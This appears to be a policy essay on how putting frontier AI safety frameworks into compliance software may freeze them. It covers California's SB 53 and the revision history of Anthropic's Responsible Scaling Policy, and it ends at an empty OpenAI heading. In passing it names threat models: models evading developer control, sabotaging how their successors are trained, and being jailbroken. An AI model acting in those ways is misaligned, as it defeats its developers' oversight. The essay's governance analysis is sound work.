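# How encoding frontier safety frameworks in compliance software can freeze them

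## Frontier safety frameworks and the software that tracks compliance

A frontier safety framework is a document that describes how an AI developer tests its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards it then applies. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Both companies began theirs voluntarily and revise them often; Anthropic has issued nine versions in under three years. Since January 2026, however, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

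If the state can fine a company for breaking the company's own safety policy, the company must be able to show that it followed the policy. In other industries, companies do much of this with compliance software, which turns rules into tasks, checks, evidence requests, approvals and reports. Before such software can apply a framework, somebody has to encode it by rewriting its prose as fields, values and workflow steps. Encoding could freeze a rule, keeping it in force after the reasons for it, or the text behind it, have changed. It might also encourage checkbox compliance, in which staff produce the evidence a checker asks for without achieving what the rule is for. Frontier frameworks are too new to provide much evidence on either problem, so most of the evidence comes from analogies with fields such as security certification, financial reporting and clinical trials.

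### What a framework contains

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, provides a usable list of the parts of a frontier safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It is the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

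A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The law counts only three kinds of incident, which are in effect its risk categories. The first is a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is a model carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

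Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, in Public.Law's copy, lists ten topics that a framework must address. The core topics form a sequence. The developer defines thresholds, which are levels of capability that require action, and assesses whether a model has reached them. It applies mitigations based on the results, then reviews the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively internally.

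Other parts of the framework support that sequence. They cover outside assessors, security for unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), response to critical safety incidents, internal governance to make sure all of this happens, and management of the risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The remaining topics are how the framework incorporates outside standards and how the developer revises it.

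SB 53 lists the topics a company's safety framework must cover but lets the company decide what to say about them. It doesn't specify, for example, how capable at biology a model may be before stronger safeguards apply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a deliberate bargain. The state trusts companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management, and it gives public bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have since taken up similar frameworks. The paper also warns that governments that respond too early risk entrenching ineffective policies, a danger the bargain is meant to reduce. SB 53 therefore keeps today's capability thresholds out of the law, but a company can still hard-code them in its own software.

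### What the law makes developers record

The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a model using more than a set amount of computing power and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It must write, implement, comply with and publish its framework. If it fails to comply with its own framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, under Business and Professions Code section 22757.15. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

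Several smaller duties also require paperwork. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, although the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company can establish that defence much more easily with dated records of who checked what than from memory.

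None of this requires anyone to buy software. A California State Assembly analysis describes amendments in an earlier draft that would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted sections on frameworks and incident reporting do not require audits. The legal pressure to keep records therefore comes from penalties and reporting requirements, not from a statutory auditor who demands evidence in a particular format. This matters for the argument about freezing because, in older fields, the effects of software have often been hard to separate from those of auditors' expectations.

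A large developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. A developer that reviews its framework in good faith and changes nothing has met this requirement. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require a developer to get permission for any change, including one that loosens a safeguard.

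### The parts of compliance software

Products differ, but most are variations on the same handful of components.

The control library is the central database. A control is a specific safeguard or procedure that someone can check, such as a quarterly review of who has access to model weights. Its entry would typically hold an identifier, a short name, the source text, an owner, a frequency and the type of evidence required. Short names like these already appear in legal commentary on SB 53. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) shortens the statute's topic on revision to "Framework Maintenance" and its topic on internal use to "Internal Use Risk Management". The software usually also has a store of policies, with a log of changes and of the staff who have attested to reading them. GRC 20/20, writing about anti-bribery programmes, also recommends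 technology that takes in legal and regulatory feeds and routes each item to the right expert, who works out what it means for the business. Outside changes are supposed to reach the library through this routing.

The software fills the entries with evidence that it either pulls from other systems, such as a list of accounts with access to a server, or asks a person to upload. Origami Risk, a vendor, advertises that evidence is easier to produce when its software logs activity automatically. This works well for access lists but less well for capability evaluations. The software can confirm that an evaluation report exists and has a date, but it matters more whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do.

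A gate is a workflow step that blocks progress until a condition is recorded as met. In an AI lab, a gate might stop engineers from releasing a model until the biology evaluation is marked "pass" and a named executive has signed. Because the gate depends only on the database entry, it can open even if the model hasn't met the condition.

The dashboard adds up the statuses and shows managers a colour or a percentage. The auditor's view gives an outsider read-only access to the controls, the evidence and, in better products, the history of changes to the configuration. A manager who looks only at the dashboard can see that 48 of 50 controls are green, but not why a control's threshold was set where it was.

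### From a paragraph to a database record

Take an invented rule of the kind a framework might contain:

*Before we release a model or use it extensively inside the company, we will assess whether it could give meaningful help to a person with basic training who is trying to make a biological weapon. If we cannot rule this out, we will not proceed until we judge our safeguards adequate. We will repeat the assessment when the model has changed substantially.*

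A competent engineer with an afternoon to spare might encode it like this.

| Phrase in the rule | Field and value in the record | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| "release a model or use it extensively inside the company" | stage = release | Internal use |
| "meaningful help to a person with basic training" | bio_test_score, limit 60 | Whether the test measures meaningful help |
| "If we cannot rule this out" | status = pass if score is below 60 | The burden of proof |
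| "judge our safeguards adequate" | misuse_filter = on | Whether the filter is good enough for this model |
| "changed substantially" | retest every 180 days | What changed, and how much |

The third row shows the most damaging change. Under the written framework, the company has to rule the danger out before it goes ahead, so it must stop if there is doubt. In the compliance record, a low score is enough to go ahead, even though it can come from a poor test as well as from a harmless model. This reversed the burden of proof without anyone deciding to, because the status field had only two values and no option for "we don't know".

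Better design would recover some of this. The engineer could add an "inconclusive" status, a second stage for internal use, and a box in which a reviewer explains the decision. Each addition again requires a person to read and think, which takes time but seems manageable for a company that releases a modest number of models a year. Freezing is harder to fix through design. Someone chose 60 for one test and one generation of models. A year later the test may be too easy, or the biology team may have learned that a different skill matters more, and the limit will still be 60 until a person with permission to edit the record changes it.

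Published summaries of SB 53 show the same shift in meaning before any programmer encodes them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that frameworks "must be updated at least once a year". This omits the words "as appropriate", which allow a company to review its framework and leave it unchanged. A control built on that summary would mark such a company overdue even though it had complied, and the quickest way to clear the warning would be to publish a cosmetic revision. The National Law Review describes the framework as "updated within 30 days of any material change", which reads as a duty to revise. Under the statute, the 30 days begin when the company modifies its own framework, and within that time it must publish the new text with a justification, which the summary doesn't mention.

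These are short summaries for clients. A lawyer would check the statute before relying on them, but someone filling in a control library might not. Even the statute's exact wording is not enough to set up a yes/no field for "material modification", because the law does not define the term (DLA Piper, 2025). Somebody has to decide whether moving a threshold counts, or replacing one evaluation with a newer one.

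Other parts of the law encode quite well because they rest on numbers and yes/no conditions. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* sets out which companies and models the Act covers as a series of if-then steps. A company estimates the computing power behind each model, checks its revenue, and determines whether it is a large frontier developer, a frontier developer or neither. But the steps start from models a company has "trained, fine-tuned, or modified", whereas the statute also covers a company that has begun a training run it intends to take past the computing threshold. The thresholds may also change, because from January 2027 the state must consider every year whether to recommend new definitions, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

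### Bamberger's argument

The best-known general account of this problem is "Technologies of Compliance," which the law professor Kenneth Bamberger published in the *Texas Law Review* in 2010, more than a decade before frontier AI. He wrote it with the recent financial crisis in mind. Caroline Bradley set out its argument in a 2009 review for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship.

It starts from the observation that large financial firms and their regulation had become too complex to manage without automation. Programmers who build an automated compliance system have to decide what the law means before they can write it as code. Regulators had often chosen broad principles over detailed rules so that firms would use judgement, but the code turns those principles back into rules. The law the firm applies then differs from the law the regulator wrote, perhaps in ways the firm's managers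 do not fully understand.

Bamberger's second complaint is that compliance systems are produced through private, opaque processes, while legislatures and agencies make rules in public. Bamberger objected to leaving the interpretation of law to "private third-parties invisible to regulators". The work also passes between groups of specialists who communicate imperfectly, so a system for managing risk becomes a source of risk. The remedies Bradley reports are more transparency, regulators with better technical skills, closer collaboration between regulators and firms, and a recognised place for human judgement.

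This argument is more about misinterpreting rules than about outdated interpretations, but the first leads to the second, because managers who do not know how their software interprets a rule will not notice when that interpretation goes out of date.

Some evidence supports the first half of the argument. *Privacy Law's False Promise*, by the law professor Ari Waldman, examines companies that sell software for complying with privacy law, drawing on product demonstrations and interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendor executives. Waldman reports in ProMarket's *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection* that many vendors code their own version of the law into their tools without help from privacy lawyers, and that some concentrate on the parts that are easy to code. Almost 72 percent of the vendors at some point presented their products as generally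 achieving compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Most of those products addressed no more than two or three of its many requirements. One firm with 13 employees and no lawyers claimed that its technology made it easy to comply with any data-related legislation.

Waldman, quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), describes the result as "mere symbols of compliance" standing in for real protection. Cohen (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about regulation more broadly in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*. Auditors, system vendors and other compliance intermediaries have multiplied, but oversight of the information economy does not seem to have become more effective.

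How far this applies to an AI lab is debatable. Waldman studied outside vendors selling to customers who were anxious about fines and often unable to inspect the code. A frontier developer has plenty of people who can read code, and it wrote the framework itself. Whoever drafted the rule may work down the corridor from the engineer encoding it, so the misreading should be easier to catch. But the regulator is no better placed than a bank supervisor was in 2009. California sees the published framework and the summaries, but the framework duties don't entitle it to see the database record.

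### The case for encoding

Defenders of encoding can agree with Bamberger that someone has to interpret the rule. Without software, employees interpret it in meetings and emails, and teams may settle on different readings without anyone noticing. A database record at least commits the company to one reading that a reviewer can find and object to. On this view, publishing the code or showing it to a regulator would largely solve the problem Bamberger describes, which comes from keeping the code private.

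Some researchers have built tools on that principle. Catala, a programming language developed by Denis Merigoux at a French national research institute, captures and executes the logic of statutes in a form meant for both lawyers and programmers. Merigoux's adviser, Protzenko, told Communications of the ACM that it "lets you follow the very specific legal train of thought". However, the article's examples of heavily encoded law are tax and health privacy, and tax law is full of arithmetic, which is much easier to encode than a phrase like "adequate safeguards".

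Consistency is probably the strongest argument for encoding a framework in software. A gate applies the same condition to every model, even one whose launch is late, and anyone who wants an exception has to leave a record. NYU's *Compliance Personnel*, which deals with automated trading, says computer-guided decisions can reinforce a trader's mindful adherence to the rules. But it also calls automation a double-edged sword, and notes that traders and their supervisors already struggle to maintain their own intuition as machines take over more decisions.

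Encoding a framework in well-built software should also make it *easier* to revise. When a company changes a threshold in a central library, the new value can apply to every project that afternoon. With a paper system, the company has to reissue checklists and hope that people throw away the old ones. Waldman, too, accepts that outside vendors can do useful work and can design platforms that give companies the information they need to comply, but he objects when the tool embodies a particular interpretation of the law.

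Compliance software seems less useful to a frontier developer than to a bank. Automated checks are useful when a firm makes the same decision thousands of times a day, and a frontier developer decides on major releases far less often. Its executives could read the full framework each time, so the software would mainly give them a record of each decision.

### Lag and deterrence

Whether encoding freezes a framework or frees it is partly an empirical matter, and freezing comes in two forms that call for different evidence.

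Lag occurs when the company has revised the framework but the software still applies the old version. It is fairly easy to detect. An investigator needs the date the revision was published, the date the corresponding record in the software was changed, and a list of the decisions made in between. The configuration history that vendors advertise would supply the last two. If a lab lowered its biology threshold in March and the gate used the old limit until August, the investigator would examine the models released in those months. The investigator would also need to know when the revision was meant to take effect, because some delays would be innocent, such as a transition period written into the new version.

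Deterrence occurs when the work of changing the software discourages the company from revising the framework. It is hard to detect because a revision that never happened leaves few traces. The most direct evidence would be internal messages, for example ones showing that managers postponed a proposal to add a risk category because the control library, the gates and the staff training would all need rework. Without such messages, one could compare how often the company revised the encoded parts of its framework and the parts it left as prose, before and after it adopted the software. A slowdown only in the encoded parts would suggest deterrence, but a general slowdown would prove little, since frameworks may change less as they mature.

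The law itself also discourages revision. A company that must publish a justification within 30 days of a material change has a reason to hesitate, even if it keeps its framework on paper. Companies also have a reason to make vaguer promises if they could have to pay $1 million for breaking a specific one. Anyone who wants to blame software for a stale framework has to account for these effects first.

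SB 53 gives developers more reason to fix lag than to fix deterrence. A developer whose gates lag behind its published framework may be failing to comply with that framework, and if it cites a green dashboard as proof of compliance, it may also be making a misleading statement. It faces no comparable risk when the cost of reconfiguring a database deters it from updating the framework. The company must review its framework every year, but it decides whether an update is appropriate, and a review that concludes none is appropriate satisfies the rule on its face even if the real reason was that cost.

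### What vendors now sell

Vendors of general compliance software have begun to offer services for AI. Mitratech, for instance, combines automated software with in-house advisers and lists "AI governance oversight" among the areas they cover, according to a promotional article in TechBullion. That label is broad enough that it could describe both a hospital tracking the chatbots its staff use and a lab deciding whether to release a model.

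No product on the market has been shown to cover SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (a voluntary route to complying with the EU AI Act), or a developer's own framework. There is also no documented case of a lab running its framework on compliance software. Such products may well exist, and a lab with hundreds of engineers could build its own tool and never mention it. But for now, claims that software is freezing frontier frameworks, or keeping them current, are predictions.

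## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: nine versions in under three years

Anthropic's framework is the oldest of its kind, and its public revision history shows the changes a compliance tool would have had to track. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its first version in September 2023. Their review, which gives their own views, appeared on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

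The first version defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards matched to a level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause a model's development and release if the model was about to reach the next level before the matching safeguards were ready. Most later changes to the policy concern how firmly that promise should bind the company.

The table below lists every version. The dates and most of the changes come from the notes that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page. The entry for version 3.4 is partly inferred. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the dates that such reports cover and to the rules on redaction. The notes on earlier versions mention neither change, so both probably arrived with 3.4. The last column concerns a hypothetical tool that had faithfully encoded the previous version.

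| Version | In force from | Main changes | What the tool would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | Building from scratch |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Doubles the evaluation interval to six months; widens an exception for cases where competitors lack safeguards | New value, new logic |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; requires a fresh look at thresholds after each upgrade of safeguards | New thresholds in existing categories, new logic |
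| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard must stop | New value, or nothing if the tool had no list of attackers |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaces most threshold-triggered commitments with risk reports and a roadmap | New values, new categories, new logic |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause | Nothing, unless the tool had measured the wrong thing |
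| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, a say in external review | New logic |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; changes how Anthropic updates its risk findings between reports | New value, new logic |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Probably changes the coverage dates and redaction rules for risk reports | New values, probably new logic |

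There is no later version. When Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy page, on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the current one.

Six of these eight revisions probably needed new logic, such as an extra approver or a new event that triggers a review, which somebody has to design and test. Defenders of encoding are right that well-built software lets a company change a threshold everywhere in an afternoon, but only version 2.2 looks like the simple change of value that a central library handles best. Revisions have also become more frequent. Anthropic took almost thirteen months to get from the first version to the second, but issued five versions in the 134 days from 24 February to 8 July 2026.

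### The evaluations that finished three days late

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to repeat its capability evaluations every three months. When the company reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed the latest round three days late. Its teams had used the time to improve elicitation, the prompting and other techniques testers use to draw out the most a model can do, and Anthropic judged that the evaluations were better as a result. Version 2.0 clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months so that teams would not have to rush.

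A gate with a three-month limit would have turned red for those three days. The team could have kept it green by running weaker tests on time, but weaker tests make a model look safer than it is. That would have defeated the purpose of the deadline, which is to stop dangerous capabilities from going unnoticed.

The same review found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This looks more serious than the late finish, but the gate would have passed these evaluations because they had dated reports. Anthropic thought there was a low risk that it had badly underestimated its models, and began tracking the gaps.

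Two more of the shortfalls would have been awkward to encode. The policy mentioned a safety buffer covering a sixfold scale-up between tests, but in one domain Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer and could not confidently predict one with its techniques. If the software had required that number, somebody would have been tempted to make one up. Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with ones it considered stronger. On one reading, the policy required an amendment first, and strict software would have kept the placeholders.

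Anthropic missed a deadline by three days and then doubled the time allowed. Suspicion is reasonable, especially as the only evidence that the delay helped is the company's own account. Still, the overrun was small, and Anthropic disclosed it along with more embarrassing findings. The company concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. The second conclusion is a point in favour of software.

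### A threshold split in two and joined again

Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for automated AI research. The concern is that models able to do AI research could speed up progress so much that every other danger in the policy arrives sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

In version 2.1, Anthropic separated two levels of this ability. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms. The levels called for different safeguards. At the lower one, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case, a document identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

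Suppose a tool had stored one record for AI research, marked "reached" or "not reached", before the threshold was split in two. An engineer could safely have copied "not reached" into both new records. A status of "reached" would have been harder to transfer, because the old record didn't show which of the two levels the model had reached. Someone would have had to reassess the original evaluations. When a company splits a threshold, its old results don't always carry over, and the person updating the software may not be qualified to reclassify them.

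The split lasted less than eleven months. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming very difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had promised to do so when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5. That promise was separate from the policy, so a control library copied from the policy would have omitted it. Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the lower level in version 3.0.

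The new single threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so "double the rate of progress" means an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity need not produce anything like that, since more research effort does not bring a proportional gain in results.

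A tool built on version 3.0 might have tracked the wrong quantity, such as the amount of code each researcher produces. Anthropic presented version 3.1 as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, so a compliance team could have concluded that there was nothing to update and kept the error.

### What version 3.0 replaced

Until February 2026, the policy was largely a set of if-then rules. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

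In version 3.0 Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept a firm commitment to its existing ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (models that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons) and security for model weights. More demanding measures, such as protecting weights from theft by states, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also stopped describing the policy as a promise to hold back until risks were acceptable.

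Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research at the frontier.

Two kinds of document took over much of the policy's earlier role. A risk report, due every three to six months, describes what Anthropic's models can do, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and why the company thinks it is right to proceed. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The company grades its own progress on them.

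The risk categories changed too. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic added high-stakes sabotage, in which a model with access to sensitive systems manipulates how its successors are trained or used. It divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, without explaining why.

An engineer could have encoded the old rule as a gate that stayed shut until someone recorded that the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 has fewer such conditions and more dates and approvals. For example, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its own risk with that of its competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Software can check whether they approved it, but not whether the comparison was fair.

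Anthropic chose this looseness deliberately. It explains in version 3.4 that it cannot yet specify in advance, in great detail, which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore asks for strong arguments, and accepts that people will disagree about what a good one looks like. This leaves fewer numbers to go out of date, but it increases the risk of checkbox compliance, because a perfunctory report would satisfy a "report published" field as well as a careful one.

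The Roadmap can also change without a new version of the policy. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounties. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. Version 3.4 of the policy still lists much the same thing as a plan, so a tool that tracked only new versions of the policy would have kept treating the goal as unfinished.

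### A tool that takes 90 days to update

If Anthropic had encoded the policy in software that took 90 days to update, and had started work when version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, version 3.0 would have been ready on 25 May. By then version 3.2 had been in force for almost four weeks, and version 3.3 was due the next day.

During those 90 days the tool would have kept applying version 2.2. It would have wrongly required an affirmative case for any model that reached the abolished lower level of AI research, and it would have had no entry for the new sabotage category and no reminder that a risk report was due. After 25 May it would have made different mistakes, such as letting Anthropic choose an outside reviewer without the Trust's approval, which version 3.2 requires.

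If the team had then started on whichever version was current, it would have loaded version 3.2 on 23 August, six weeks after 3.4 replaced 3.3. It would have loaded 3.4 on 21 November. The tool would have been out of date for 270 days in a row.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 90 days. A tool that took two weeks to update would have been out of date for 70 days, spread over five periods. A lab with its own engineers could probably update its tool that quickly, at least for the smaller revisions. The shortest gap between versions was 27 days, so a tool that took longer than that to update would have been out of date for the entire time at least one version was in force.

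Because Anthropic wrote the policy, it could also have prevented the lag by having the software team start before each version was final, or by setting the effective date for when the tool was ready. A customer waiting for an outside vendor's update has much less control over when the software work starts or when the policy takes effect.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0. He had helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He argues that binding commitments about a fast-changing technology are much harder to get right than he once believed, and that getting them wrong does damage.

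The first kind of damage is to risk assessment. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to meet much stricter security standards. Karnofsky thinks no company could meet them in time without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years. So the people assessing the model knew that one answer could be ruinous for the company. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but he felt pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds. Compliance software would add to that pressure, because a gate that shuts automatically when an assessor enters "reached" makes the consequences of that answer more certain.

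Karnofsky also expects people to satisfy only the letter of a rule when they think the rule is unreasonable. This is checkbox compliance with a more sympathetic explanation, since staff may care about safety and still resent spending months on a measure that they think does little for it. In security, for example, the old policy drew attention to protecting model weights, and Karnofsky worries that Anthropic may have neglected duller improvements that would have guarded against more kinds of attack.

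His third point is that the evidence may not show whether a model is above or below a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models' risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A model can remain in this uncertain position for a long time, and a record with only two possible statuses cannot represent it.

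However, Karnofsky believes that without something very like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and they did so because the goal had been publicly declared. He concludes that a company should commit to targets that are ambitious but achievable, and the old policy's higher levels were not achievable.

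He began pushing for the revision in February 2025, and version 3.0 came out a year later. In the meantime, he says, the old rules were distorting the company's work every day. This resembles deterrence, the form of freezing in which the difficulty of making a change delays it, but he attributes the difficulty to people treating the policy as a binding promise and does not mention compliance software. If reputation alone can delay a revision for a year, a researcher who later finds an encoded framework becoming outdated should not be quick to blame the software.

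### The case for commitments that are hard to loosen

Karnofsky designed the change he is defending, and his employer benefits from it. Critics reply that a commitment is useful because it is hard to loosen. A developer can easily promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability when that level is years away. The promise constrains the developer only once stopping would be expensive, and by then the developer has a strong incentive to conclude that the promise was unwise.

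techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts this well, partly because it doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. It accepts that the reasoning behind version 3.0 was sound and that nobody had to lie, and finds this the worrying part, since the commitment "still did not survive once it became a disadvantage". It also points out that in the month of the rewrite Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

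Williams and Freund explain that the pause commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, because doing so would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. An actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. They think a risk report describing the risk as unacceptable but justifying release anyway would not provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

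Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but it improved as they studied it, partly because the old commitment had been weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones, and they had already doubted that the company would pause. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the promise and later use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the extra risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the third, although they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

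Their reasoning is persuasive about this promise, because the exception made it less binding than many people had thought, but it is less persuasive as a general defence of flexibility.

The policy has also loosened in smaller ways. Version 2.2, for example, excluded sophisticated insiders in the same month that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. Some of these smaller changes drew far less attention than the larger ones.

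Encoding a rule in software makes it harder to change, but this would do little to prevent the deliberate loosening that critics fear, and it would delay small corrections that hardly anyone objects to. A board that has decided to drop a commitment can order an engineer to delete the gate, while a biology team that wants to reword a threshold, as in version 3.3, has to persuade somebody to schedule the work. Rules meant to make loosening harder than tightening would have to bind the board itself.

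### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026, the new policy's AI research threshold came up as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus had to describe the risks to investors, and in an amended version the company warned that "we may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*).

In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic now stated that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its forecasts for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on anything its existing models had shown. The day before, it had written in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

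Both statements can be true, because either one very capable model or a faster trend across models can meet the threshold. A database that keeps one record per model would have had no place to record the trend. It could list every model as "not reached" when the company as a whole had reached the threshold.

An exact numerical limit would also have caused problems. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A tool with a limit of 2 would have shown a pass without indicating how close or uncertain the result was.

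Karnofsky says that under the old policy, a finding like this would have called for security that Anthropic could not achieve without something close to a pause. Version 3.4 instead calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, closer study of the models' behaviour and externally reviewed risk reports. Karnofsky's supporters can say that Anthropic made an unwelcome finding early, based on a forecast, because the finding no longer threatened to stop the company. Critics can say that the finding was easy to make because it had so few consequences. The prospectus complicates both interpretations, because a company can be sued for omitting a serious risk from its prospectus.

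Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. More changes may be coming. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October Roadmap included plans for a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

### A second framework for the law

None of these changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy altered the document that Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53. Before the law took effect in January 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said this framework would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

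The two documents define catastrophe differently. SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for casualties and damage and lists the kinds of incident that count. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The compliance framework therefore covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic removed from the voluntary policy in version 3.0, and cyberattacks, which were never a formal category there. A single document would have had to either include categories that Anthropic left out of its own policy or fall short of the statute.

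This arrangement does protect the living policy. Anthropic can change a threshold in it without making a material modification to its legal framework, so it doesn't have to publish a justification. It can also set ambitious goals without risking a penalty for missing them. A company that could be penalized over every line of its policy would have good reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments.

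The drawback is that the state probably cannot enforce the commitments people argue about most. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary policy. It did so openly and gave its reasons, but the law did not require either for that document.

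With the two frameworks split, a company would naturally use compliance software for the one that carries penalties and leave the voluntary policy as prose that experts can revise. Freezing is therefore more likely in the compliance framework. But both frameworks cover biological weapons and sabotage. Each time Anthropic revises one of those thresholds in the voluntary policy, it must either make the same change in the compliance framework or use two different thresholds for the same danger. Making the same change means updating the software and, if the change is material, publishing a justification.

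## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: when the risk arises before release

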